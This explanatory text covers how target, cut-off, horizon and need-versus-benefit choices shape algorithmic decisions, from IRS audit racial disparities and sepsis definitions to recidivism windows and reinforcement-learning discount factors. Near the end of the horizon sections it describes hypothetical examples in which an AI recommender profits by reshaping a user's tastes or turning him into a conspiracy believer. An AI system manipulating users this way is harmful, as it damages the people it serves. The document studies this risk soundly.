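Unlike the hospital patients, who were selected for extra help, people selected for a tax audit receive a demand for documents, and the government often withholds their refund until they respond. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, chooses whom to audit. Their data covered about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits of them.

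They also had nearly 72,000 audits from 2010 to 2014 in which the IRS chose taxpayers at random and checked their returns almost line by line. These audits can show what a different selection rule would have found, whereas ordinary audits reveal errors only among people the IRS already suspected.

Tax returns do not record race. Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood, then used it to calculate the racial gap in audit rates in two ways. The first method weights every return by this probability, which understates the gap if Black taxpayers are audited more than other taxpayers with the same names and neighbourhoods. The second fits a straight line relating audit rates to the probability, which overstates the gap if a high probability is correlated with something else that makes audits more likely, such as poverty.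 The two methods erred in these directions in North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The gap was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, which is large compared with the overall audit rate of about half of one percent.

Most of this gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers that was worth up to $6,143 in 2014 for a family with three or more children. The credit is *refundable*, so if it exceeds the tax a claimant owes, the government pays the claimant the difference. The IRS audited 1.45 percent of claimants and 0.31 percent of other taxpayers.

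Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but that accounts for only about a fifth of the gap. Elzayn and colleagues attribute 70 to 73 percent of it to unequal audit rates among claimants, though this share ranges from 32 to 83 percent under other ways of dividing up the gap. By the more cautious estimate, the IRS audited 3.00 percent of Black claimants and 1.04 percent of other claimants.

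Software selects most of these returns without human review and without information on race, so deliberate discrimination by auditors is an unlikely cause. Larger underpayments by Black claimants would not fully explain the disparity either, because when Elzayn and colleagues grouped claimants by how much tax they had underreported, Black claimants had a higher audit rate in every group.

### Why the target reverses the disparity

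Elzayn and colleagues then treated the randomly audited claimants as the whole population and worked out which 1.45 percent of them different rules would select. One pair of rules ranked returns by overclaimed refundable credits (the EITC and two similar credits), and another by total underreported tax from any source. In each pair, an "oracle" rule used the true amounts the audits had found, and a prediction rule used a machine-learning model's estimates from information available before an audit.

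| How returns are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Overclaimed credits, true amounts | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Total underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Total underreported tax, true amounts | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Both rules that target credits select Black claimants more often, and both rules that target total tax select them less often.

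To see why, consider two imaginary claimants. Ann claims a nephew who lived with her for only five months of the year, when the law requires more than six, and so receives $3,000 too much in credits. Ben runs a building firm and hides most of his income. He receives $2,000 in credits he isn't entitled to and fails to pay $15,000 in tax on the hidden income. A rule that targets overclaimed credits ranks Ann first, with $3,000 to Ben's $2,000, but one that targets total underreported tax ranks Ben first, with $17,000 to Ann's $3,000.

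The law caps each credit, so even the worst overclaim is worth only a few thousand dollars. The largest overclaims usually involve children, because families with more children can claim more. Hidden income has no such limit, so the largest total errors mostly come from people like Ben, whose real income is far too high for the credit. Of the returns the credit oracle selected, 80 percent wrongly claimed a dependant and 27 percent underreported business income. For the oracle that used total tax, the figures were 27 and 86 percent.

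Elzayn and colleagues estimate that 26.6 percent of Black claimants wrongly claimed a dependant, compared with 16.3 percent of other claimants. They suggest that the rules are partly responsible for this gap. Someone who helps raise an unmarried partner's child generally cannot claim that child, and Black Americans are less likely to be married.

Similar proportions of Black and other claimants underreported business income (15.9 and 18.1 percent), but about 0.05 percent of Black claimants were among the top 1 percent of underreporting cases, compared with 0.21 percent of the others. The IRS audits so few claimants that these extreme cases largely determine who is selected when total tax is the target. Across most of the range, Black claimants tended to have larger total errors than other claimants, so an analyst who looked only at typical claimants would have predicted the wrong direction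 for the disparity.

The IRS keeps its selection method secret, so the evidence that it was targeting credits is indirect, though fairly strong. Three quarters of the audited EITC returns came from the Dependent Database, a program that, according to public documents, is meant to find people who do not qualify for refundable credits. The simulated model that predicted overclaimed credits also produced a gap of 1.75 percentage points, close to the actual 1.96.

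This priority has a political history. In 1997 the Clinton administration agreed with House Republicans to step up enforcement in return for keeping the credit's funding. *IRS disproportionately audits Black taxpayers*, an account of the research from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that some people in government think it is more important to avoid paying out money wrongly than to collect all the tax owed. On that view, a dollar of overclaimed credit should count for more than a dollar of hidden income. But Elzayn and colleagues point out that Congress does not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits first.

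### Whether people underpay, or by how much

After deciding which kind of error to look for, an agency still has to choose between predicting the chance that a return contains an error and predicting the expected size of the error. Suppose one return has a 90 percent chance of a $500 error and another has a 30 percent chance of a $20,000 error. A model that predicts whether tax is missing ranks the first return higher, while a model that predicts how much is missing ranks the second higher, because its expected error is $6,000, compared with $450 for the first.

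Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, studied how the choice of outcome affects taxpayers at different incomes. They found that predicting how much income a taxpayer underreported, instead of whether they underreported any, moved audits substantially towards people with high incomes and also brought in more revenue. This makes sense because people with low incomes have less income to underreport, so their errors are smaller, though they may be just as frequent.

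The choice of outcome can also affect the racial disparity in audits. According to SIEPR, an early version of the audit study found that predicting whether someone had underreported at least $100 would lead to more audits of Black taxpayers, while predicting the amount would lead to more audits of others. In the later version, however, Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that this distinction explains the actual disparity once the IRS has decided to look for overclaimed credits. One plausible reason is that credits are capped, so the errors vary much less in size. The effect of this choice may therefore depend on what the agency has already decided to look for.

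### What the target does not explain

The target accounts for only part of the disparity. If the IRS could identify overclaimed credits perfectly, it would still audit Black claimants more often, but the gap would be 1.08 percentage points instead of 1.96. Nearly half of the gap must come from something else, and prediction errors are one likely source. The IRS checks whether a claimed child belongs to the taxpayer's household partly by using birth records, which are much more likely to lack the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers. Elzayn and colleagues found some evidence that different inputs could reduce the disparity without causing the IRS to miss many more overclaims.

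Targeting total tax would also raise the average cost of an audit. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income cost the IRS an average of $369.70, compared with $23.09 for other claimants. If the IRS switched from targeting predicted credit overclaims to targeting predicted total tax, the share of audits involving substantial business income would rise from 3 to 93 percent, and the average cost would rise from about $33 to about $345.

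In return, the average audit would uncover $10,164 instead of $5,952, so the extra revenue would far exceed the extra cost. The government might not receive all of that money, because the figures don't account for appeals or uncollected debts. An agency with a fixed number of trained examiners might also have to audit fewer claimants. Elzayn and colleagues therefore tested a version that kept the proportion of business audits at its existing level. With this limit, targeting total tax selected more Black claimants than without it, but still fewer than targeting credits.

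These results all come from simulations on past audits, and the simulations compare rules by how much tax the audits detect. An agency may have other aims, such as deterring fraud or sparing honest taxpayers from audits, and Elzayn and colleagues did not try to find the best overall policy.

### What the IRS has changed

In September 2023 the IRS (2023) told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that its own work had confirmed the general findings. It promised far fewer audits of refundable credits by mail and changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. It also announced two pilot schemes for selecting EITC cases and said it would publish the results. A year later, an advisory subcommittee's letter to the Treasury Department (2024) reported that the IRS no longer took a fixed number of cases from some categories, a method that ignored considerable differences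 between early and late filers. The IRS instead selected the most productive cases as returns came in.

According to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's watchdog for tax administration, the division responsible for these credits started 183,607 EITC audits in fiscal year 2023 and 86,521 in 2024, a fall of 53 percent. Its other audits more than doubled. This shift probably narrowed the overall racial gap, since so much of the gap came from EITC audits. But reducing the number of EITC audits does not change the target, and Black claimants could still make up the same share of those audited.

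One of the two pilots uses machine learning to find claimants who do not qualify for refundable credits, so it predicts the old target in a new way. The other looks for overstated business expenses on returns that claim credits, and TIGTA describes it as a test of the finding by Elzayn and colleagues. This pilot comes closer to changing the target, although it covers only expenses that the IRS can check by mail. Neither pilot had produced results by May 2025, and the IRS does not appear to have published any since. TIGTA also found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity, so it could not tell whether the changes were working.

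The way the IRS measures the success of its audits is a further problem. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, examined the "no-change rate", the share of audits that bring in no additional revenue. The IRS treats a low rate as a sign that it is auditing the right people. But if a taxpayer does not answer its letters, the IRS usually disallows the claim and records the audit as a change, which lowers the rate just as finding an error would. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers were more likely not to respond, and GAO warned that planning future audits from past results could steer them towards people who don't answer letters rather than people who owe money. It recommended calculating the rate without the non-response cases. In January 2025, this and GAO's five other recommendations were still open.

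Conditions since then have not favoured a target that needs more expensive audits. Audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal year 2025 as thousands of auditors and other staff left, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the share of refundable credits paid out wrongly rose from 21.9 percent in 2024 to 26.5 percent in 2025. That increase gives the IRS a reason to keep looking for overclaimed credits. In September 2026, *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reported that audits still focused overwhelmingly on people at the two ends of the income scale.

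### When more information makes a decision worse

A court that wants to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime has much less choice of label than a hospital or tax authority, because it can observe arrests but not crimes. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding a feature to a model may improve its predictions of re-arrest but worsen its predictions of crime. Including every feature that makes predictions more accurate, as many researchers recommend, can therefore backfire when the label is a proxy.

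They derive a rule that builders should leave out a feature if, given the other features in the model, it is correlated with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. This often happens when a feature has little to do with the true outcome but directly affects the label. In their example, a person's neighbourhood may be only weakly related to crime, but it strongly affects who gets arrested because police patrol some areas much more heavily than others.

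Suppose a court has equal numbers of defendants from two neighbourhoods who are otherwise identical on paper. In the north, 20 percent will commit another crime and police will arrest 60 percent of those who do, so the re-arrest rate is 12 percent. In the south, 24 percent will commit another crime but police will arrest only 30 percent of them, so the re-arrest rate is 7.2 percent.

A model without neighbourhood as an input gives everyone the same risk of re-arrest, 9.6 percent. Adding neighbourhood makes the predictions of re-arrest more accurate, at 7.2 percent for defendants from the south and 12 percent for the rest. But if a judge can release half the defendants and picks those with the lowest scores, everyone released will come from the south, and 24 percent of them will commit another crime. Without neighbourhood in the model, the judge would have released a mixture of the two groups,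 and about 22 percent would have committed another crime. The model that leads to more crime would still score better on an ordinary accuracy test, because the test also uses arrests.

If only 18 percent of the southern defendants went on to commit another crime, neighbourhood would pass the test, because the model would correctly rate them as lower risk. The model would still exaggerate neighbourhood's importance, because re-arrest rates would be 12 and 5.4 percent when the true rates of reoffending were 20 and 18. Neighbourhood could then do harm by outweighing a more informative feature, such as a defendant's criminal record.

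The rule is also difficult to apply, because it depends on the correlation between a feature and an outcome that nobody has recorded. Builders have to estimate this correlation from other evidence, such as surveys of self-reported offences, or make an assumption about how the label was produced. For tax audits, GAO's findings give some idea of what to look for. People who move often may be more likely to miss a letter from the IRS, whether or not they owe anything. If unanswered letters count as errors, a model that uses how often people move could predict recorded audit results more accurately and still select more people whose returns were correct.

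## Choosing cut-offs, start times and horizons

An agency that has chosen an outcome must still decide how severe a case must be to count, when to start timing and how long to wait for the outcome. People often copy these details from a standard or an earlier paper. Some of them make almost no difference, but others more than double the number of cases counted or reverse a policy's first action.

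### When sepsis begins

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Hospitals want software that warns them a few hours before sepsis begins, but medical records do not include its start time, so researchers infer it from other entries. The most common research definition, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which rates organ failure. Researchers count an infection as suspected if the patient had a blood culture and a course of antibiotics close together.

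The definition does not specify whether sepsis starts with the organ failure, with the suspicion of infection or with whichever comes first, and published studies use all three readings. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, applied each reading to intensive care records from a Boston hospital and found between 867 and 2,178 admissions with sepsis, depending on the definition.

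They then trained three types of model on each reading to predict sepsis six hours ahead, and compared them by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen case higher than a randomly chosen non-case. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Sepsis begins with | Boosted trees | Neural network | Survival model |
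|---|---|---|---|
| Organ failure | 0.832 | 0.805 | 0.799 |
| Suspected infection | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Whichever comes first | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.780 |

Changing the definition changed AUROC by 0 to 0.06, while changing the model changed it by 0.01 to 0.05. The boosted trees came first and the survival model last under every definition, so a team that tested all three models on one definition would have picked the same model whichever definition it used. But someone comparing AUROCs from papers that used different definitions could easily be misled, because the worst model at predicting suspected infection (0.844) scored higher than the best model at predicting whichever event comes first (0.829).

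Much of this gap comes from which patients stayed in the data. Cohen and colleagues left out anyone who developed sepsis within four hours of entering intensive care. Taking the earlier of two events as the onset gives many patients an earlier onset time, so more of them are excluded. When they applied the strictest exclusions to every definition of onset, the gap between "suspected infection" and "whichever comes first" shrank from 4.0 points to 2.2 for the trees, and from more than 6 points to 1.5 or less for the other two models.

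Cohen and colleagues varied the period around the suspected infection in which the SOFA score had to worsen. This changed the number of patients considerably but had little effect on accuracy.

A high AUROC does not make a reading correct. Cohen and colleagues consider organ failure the most clinically meaningful starting point, but all three models predicted the suspicion of infection better.

### One model, three official definitions

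In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and changed only the definition of sepsis used to judge it. The model comes from Epic, a medical software company, and 78 health care organisations were using this version by May 2025. The researchers trained it on local data using the Sepsis-3 definition, then ran it for almost six months of 2024 at nine hospitals in one health system. It scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, across 198,494 hospital visits. Clinicians did not see the scores, so the model could not influence treatment.

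| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model building | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event (ASE) | Public health surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 0.11 |

*AUPRC* is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of cases that set off an alarm. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall.

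The model does best on SEP-1 by AUROC but on Sepsis-3 by AUPRC. One reason is that precision, unlike AUROC, depends on how common the outcome is. At one threshold, the model caught 82 percent of Sepsis-3 cases and falsely flagged 19 percent of the other patients, and 11.4 percent of its alarms were correct. If the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same but sepsis were only as common as under SEP-1, about 5 percent of alarms would be correct.

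A model that scored patients at random would have an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of visits with sepsis. The AUPRC of Epic's model is about 8 times this baseline for Sepsis-3, 13 times for SEP-1 and 6 times for ASE, so SEP-1 again ranks first. Dutta and colleagues nonetheless summarise performance as highest for Sepsis-3.

The scores were identical in all three comparisons, so the same patients would have set off an alarm. The comparisons differed only in which alarms counted as correct. A hospital might reject the model based on its ASE results when it would have adopted it based on its SEP-1 results.

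The choice of which visits to include had an equally large effect. About 68 percent of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Very few of those patients had sepsis, and they are easy to rank below sicker patients. Counting only patients whom the hospital admitted from the emergency department lowered AUROC on Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75, but raised AUPRC slightly, to 0.26. AUROC also fell to 0.75 when the researchers counted only predictions from before a doctor ordered a lactic acid test, which can mean the doctor already suspects sepsis.

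### How long is long-term unemployment?

Employment offices in many countries try to identify newly unemployed people who are likely to stay out of work for a long time. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2021) reports that "long" means more than 12 months in Germany but more than six in the Flemish employment service's model. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics sets the threshold at 27 weeks, according to *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019). Someone who finds a job after eight months therefore counts as long-term unemployed under the Flemish and US definitions but not under the German one.

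One of Austria's models predicts whether a person will work for at least three of the next seven months. Requiring three months of work also shortens the time available for finding a job. Someone who starts a permanent job in the sixth month counts as a failure because less than three months remain.

Moving the cut-off can change who gets help, depending on how people's prospects differ. Suppose Clara is equally likely to find work after 4 months or after 14, while David works in a seasonal trade and will certainly be out of work for 10 months.

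| | Chance of more than 6 months | Chance of more than 12 months | Expected duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 50% | 50% | 9 months |
| David | 100% | 0% | 10 months |

An office with only one place to offer would help David under a six-month cut-off and Clara under a 12-month cut-off, even if both models were perfectly accurate.

An office can avoid building the cut-off into its model by predicting the duration of unemployment instead. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) did this in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, using German records on 274,515 jobseekers. About 15 percent of cases in these data pass the 12-month cut-off. Supporting the quarter of jobseekers with the longest predicted durations would reach 56 percent of those who go on to pass 12 months. Moving the cut-off to six months would change that percentage, but the office would still help the same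 people.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that ranking people by expected duration is the best way to find those who will be unemployed for longer than any given cut-off, if the prediction errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread for everyone. Two people's chances of passing a cut-off then always have the same order as their expected durations. Clara and David don't meet this condition because her future is much less certain than his, and their case shows that ranking by expected duration is not always best. The German model also has its own cut-off, since it counts every period of unemployment longer than 24 months as 24 months.

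### Follow-up windows for re-arrest

Models of reoffending need a follow-up window. Two years is a common choice, and COMPAS uses it. *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) instead counts arrests within three years of release from prison. Police arrested 59 percent of the prisoners in its data within that time.

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) used windows of both six months and two years, and counted a new charge only if it led to a conviction. It combined the two windows with six types of crime to create 12 prediction problems. Complex "black-box" models did not predict significantly better than models simple enough for a person to follow on any of the 12. As with sepsis, the results of comparing models changed little under different definitions.

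Designers must also choose when the window starts, because a person in jail has little opportunity to commit a crime outside. *WCLD* (2023), a dataset of criminal cases from Wisconsin, starts its two-year window on the day of the judgment and treats the outcome as missing for anyone sentenced to more than 180 days. The window could instead start at the end of each sentence, but defendants often serve more or less time than the court gave them.

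The 180-day rule still gives defendants unequal time in which to reoffend. A defendant who serves all 180 days has about 550 days of freedom left in the window, while one who avoids jail has 730. Suppose both would reoffend at the same steady rate while free, and the one who avoids jail has a 40 percent chance of reoffending within the window. The jailed defendant's chance is then only 32 percent. A model trained on these labels could learn that people with short jail sentences are safer, when they only had less time to reoffend.

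Some such corrections make little difference. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) re-examined the two-year data that the news organisation ProPublica had used to test COMPAS. Some people appeared to have committed their new offences while in custody, but removing those people would lower the reoffending rate by less than one percentage point.

Accuracy may also change little with the window. In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), a model that predicted complications from blood tests had an AUROC of 0.682 for the next 10 days and 0.644 for the next two years. But we can't tell from accuracy alone how many people would move into or out of the highest-risk group if a court or hospital switched windows. Many could, even if the two sets of scores were closely correlated. Measuring this requires scoring the same people for both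 windows and comparing the lists.

### How far ahead a policy looks

A policy that acts repeatedly needs a horizon as well, and the discount factor γ usually sets it. Most of the weight falls on rewards in roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

One might expect an agent to become steadily more patient as γ rises, switching once from quick rewards to slow ones. A fork with two branches shows that it can also switch back. The left branch pays 8 at once. The right branch pays nothing at first, then 50, and then takes 50 away. The example is adapted from Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, where the left branch pays 10. The right branch is worth

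0 + 50γ − 50γ² = 50γ(1 − γ)

which is more than 8 only if γ is between 0.2 and 0.8.

| γ | Left branch | Right branch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 4.5 | Left |
| 0.2 | 8 | 8 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 8 | 12.5 | Right |
| 0.8 | 8 | 8 | Tie |
| 0.9 | 8 | 4.5 | Left |

A short-sighted agent goes left because it gives the 50 very little weight. A moderately patient agent goes the other way because it values the 50 but gives too little weight to the loss that follows. For a very patient agent, the two nearly cancel, so it goes left again. A designer who tested only γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 would see the same choice both times and might conclude that the discount factor doesn't matter.

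Near the switching point, a small error in γ costs little if the agent's owner really does discount the future. At γ = 0.81 the right branch is worth 7.7, so choosing it by mistake loses about 0.3. But if the owner cares about the plain total, an agent with γ = 0.79 earns 0 when it could have had 8. (An error in γ can also distort the rewards that researchers infer from a person's behaviour.)

Instead of discounting, a designer can add up the reward over a fixed number of steps and ignore everything afterwards. The best first action may then keep changing as the number of steps increases, however large it gets. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) has an example with two paths. One yields a reward of 1 at every step, while the other yields a small reward at first, say 0.1, and then alternates between 2 and 0.

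| Steps counted | Steady path | Alternating path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | Steady |
| 2 | 2 | 2.1 | Alternating |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | Steady |
| 4 | 4 | 4.1 | Alternating |
| 5 | 5 | 4.1 | Steady |

The choice keeps alternating between odd and even horizons forever. Carroll and colleagues built this case deliberately and think real systems are very unlikely to switch so often. In another of their examples, an AI system can change a person's tastes. If it does, it loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then gains 9 points, then 8, and so on, falling by 1 each step. If it leaves the person alone, it gains 1 point per step. Changing the person's tastes is the best plan for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones.

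"A horizon of two steps" can describe how long the task lasts or how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose an agent earns 1 each time it stays where it is and 2 when it leaves, after which it earns nothing. If the task lasts two steps, the agent should stay once and then leave. But many systems look two steps ahead, take one action and then plan again. Such an agent always finds it best to stay now and leave on the next step, so it never leaves.

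### When the best policy stops changing

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the optimal policy stops switching once γ is close enough to 1. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) explains that the values of γ from 0 up to 1 divide into a finite number of intervals, each with a policy that is optimal throughout it. A policy that is optimal for every γ from some critical value up to 1 is called *Blackwell optimal*, after the mathematician David Blackwell.

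The number of intervals is finite because each fixed policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Any two of these returns either coincide or cross finitely many times, and there are finitely many policies to compare. In the fork, the critical value is 0.8 and the Blackwell-optimal choice is the left branch.

Discounting also makes an agent always take the steady path in the example with the alternating path. The steady path's discounted return is higher by 1/(1 + γ) − 0.1, which is more than 0.4 for every γ below 1. An agent that adds up rewards over a fixed number of steps instead switches back and forth between the paths as that number grows.

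A designer who cares about the long run could in principle set γ anywhere above the critical value, but that value is hard to find. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, point out that it depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which designers usually don't know beforehand. For example, an agent choosing between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after n steps waits only if 2γⁿ is greater than 1. This means γ must exceed about 0.87 for a delay of 5 steps and about 0.986 for a delay of 50.

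Most learning algorithms become less stable when γ is extremely close to 1, so setting it there is not an easy solution. In experiments by Samiei and colleagues, the best γ varied with the task, although the goal was always to collect as much as possible. When agents had to collect 40 rewards in a grid, the best γ corresponded to a horizon of about 16 steps if the rewards lay close together and 32 if they were more scattered. In a different task, with a distant prize that disappeared after a while, the best horizon was 128 steps.

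Naik and colleagues recommend maximising the average reward per step in tasks that never end, which removes the discount factor from the objective. This is a drawback in other tasks, because a reward received only once does not affect a long-run average. If nothing follows the fork, both branches average zero over unlimited time, so a gain of 8 scores the same as no gain.

Sometimes future rewards really do count for less. If a machine has a 1 percent chance of breaking down for good after each step, its expected total reward is exactly the discounted return with γ = 0.99. Dewanto and Gallagher call this discounting inherent to the environment. In such cases, the designer should estimate γ from the breakdown rate instead of pushing it towards 1.

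### Short-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes

A training programme may aim to raise people's earnings over ten years, but its managers cannot wait ten years to find out whether it works. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining several early measures into a *surrogate index*. An analyst fits a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the early measures, using older data that include both. The analyst then uses the model's predictions for people in a new programme in place of their long-term outcomes, which are not yet known.

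The programme's average effect on the index equals its average effect on the long-term outcome under two main conditions. The programme must affect the outcome only through the early measures, and the relationship between the measures and the outcome must be the same in the old and new data.

Suppose that in the older data, people who had a job after one year earned an average of €200,000 over ten years, and everyone else earned an average of €120,000. In an index based only on one-year employment, each additional person in work adds €80,000. A scheme that pushes people into the first available job raises one-year employment from 50 to 60 percent, so its estimated gain is €8,000 per person. A two-year course lowers one-year employment to 40 percent because many students are still in class, so its estimated loss is €8,000 per person. If the qualification actually raises ten-year earnings by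 €20,000, the index ranks the two schemes in the wrong order. Adding qualifications to the early measures could correct this, provided that the older data include people who took similar courses.

Early results can understate or overstate a longer-term effect. *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* (2026) examined a higher penalty for speeding. Among drivers caught 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, the reduction in reoffending grew as the follow-up window lengthened from one month to 12, so an early check would have understated it. For other drivers, the effect was small and statistically insignificant at every window. In *Compounding Injustice* (2020), by contrast, the estimated effect of imprisonment on later imprisonment shrank with each year added to the window, from one year to five. The paper's explanation is that people are most likely to reoffend soon after release.

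The problem becomes harder when a system optimises the stand-in. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that can show news or clickbait. Clickbait earns more immediate engagement but makes users lose trust in the recommendations, so a system with a one-step horizon always chooses it. A longer horizon takes the later loss into account, which is partly why YouTube tried longer horizons.

But a longer horizon can also make harmful plans worthwhile. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a user called Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one, but this turns him into a believer, and the system then earns 100 points for each later one. The plan brings no net gain over one or two steps, but from three steps onwards it is the system's best option.

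## Predicting need or predicting benefit

An agency can settle its outcome, cut-off and horizon and still not know whom to help, because the people who will fare worst are not always those its programme can help most. The builders of the hospital algorithm assumed they were. Several research teams have since used randomised trials to check whether people in greater need benefit more. In some programmes they do, at least roughly, but in one they benefited less.

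### Three quantities to rank by

Let X stand for what an agency knows about a person, and Y for a good outcome, such as still having a home in a year's time. Y(0) is the outcome the person would have without the agency's help, and Y(1) is the outcome with it. The agency can predict any of three averages for people with the same X:

- *Recorded risk* comes from E[Y | X], the average outcome in past records, whether or not those people received help.
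- *Baseline risk* comes from E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome if none of them received help.
- The *treatment effect* is E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the average difference that help would make.

According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), systems in use most often predict recorded risk. Recorded risk combines outcomes for people who received help with outcomes for people who did not, so a group that an agency has helped for years can look as if it needs no help. It also goes out of date when policy changes. If a court introduces services that reduce re-arrests, a model trained on older records will overestimate defendants' risk.

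Suppose four people are in danger of losing their homes and an agency can help two of them. In the past, the agency helped 80 percent of people like Fatima, one of the four, and nobody like the other three.

| Person | Kept home, past records | Would keep home without help | Would keep home with help | Effect of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erik | 10% | 10% | 20% | +10 points |
| Fatima | 60% | 20% | 70% | +50 points |
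| Grace | 40% | 40% | 45% | +5 points |
| Hugo | 50% | 50% | 80% | +30 points |

Ranking by recorded risk selects Erik and Grace, ranking by baseline risk selects Erik and Fatima, and ranking by treatment effect selects Fatima and Hugo. Across 100 such groups of four, the agency would save 15 homes if it ranked by recorded risk, 60 if it ranked by baseline risk and 80 if it ranked by treatment effect.

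A person's baseline risk doesn't depend on what help the agency offers, but the effect of that help does. A rent subsidy and a budgeting course might suit quite different people. Liu and colleagues give the example of American courts, which use the same predictions of who will miss a court date both to decide on detention and to assign people to supervised release. Supervised release means electronic monitoring in Cook County, while a pilot programme in Queens offered counsellors and social services. There is little reason to expect the same defendants to benefit from both.

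### Do the neediest gain the most?

Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, studied a trial in rural Kenya in which the charity GiveDirectly gave poor households in randomly chosen villages about $1,000 each, or three quarters of an average household's annual spending. The researchers used 16 characteristics, such as household size and ownership of livestock, to predict how each of 4,749 eligible households would fare without the transfer and how much it would gain from receiving it. They compared the half predicted to be most deprived with the half predicted to gain most.

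Without the transfer, people in the most deprived half consumed 45 percent less than people in the half that gained most. But the transfer raised a household's annual consumption by only $247 in the most deprived half, compared with $405 in the half that gained most (adjusted for local purchasing power). Only 26 percent of the most deprived half were also in the half that gained most, whereas the overlap would have been 50 percent if the two rankings were unrelated. When the researchers used income instead of consumption, the overlap was 45 percent. The gains are less certain than the differences in poverty. For assets, the gap in gains was $34 and could easily have been due to chance.

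Much of the conflict comes from household size. The most deprived households had three members on average and those that gained most had six, yet every household received the same sum. Dividing each half's average gain by its average household size gives about $83 per person in the most deprived half and $67 in the half that gained most, which reverses the order. Haushofer and colleagues count the whole household's gain because each transfer costs the same however many people share it. They also found that the most deprived half gained as much as the half that gained most on an index of food security, which behaves more like a per-person measure. Ranking by benefit therefore requires specifying whether the benefit is the household's or each person's, and what unit it is measured in.

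Need was an even worse guide in a trial of reminders to college students. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) analysed two years of an experiment in which the City University of New York texted and emailed randomly chosen students to remind them to renew their applications for federal financial aid. In 2017, with 25,167 students, the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37 to 43 percent. The researchers then estimated what would have happened if the university had reminded only half of the students.

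For every 10,000 students, reminding a random half would have produced about 340 extra applications on time. Reminding the half who were least likely to apply would have produced about 200, and reminding the half with the largest estimated effects about 470. Targeting by need would therefore have been considerably worse than choosing at random. Athey and colleagues suggest that text reminders work best on students who are already close to applying. Students who had dropped out before the reminders were sent, for example, responded less.

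The reminders raised the application rate by about 4 percentage points among the students least likely to apply, and by 9.4 points among those with the largest estimated effects. If every student's true effect lay within the estimated range of roughly 0 to 15 points, at least a third of the students on each list must have been missing from the other.

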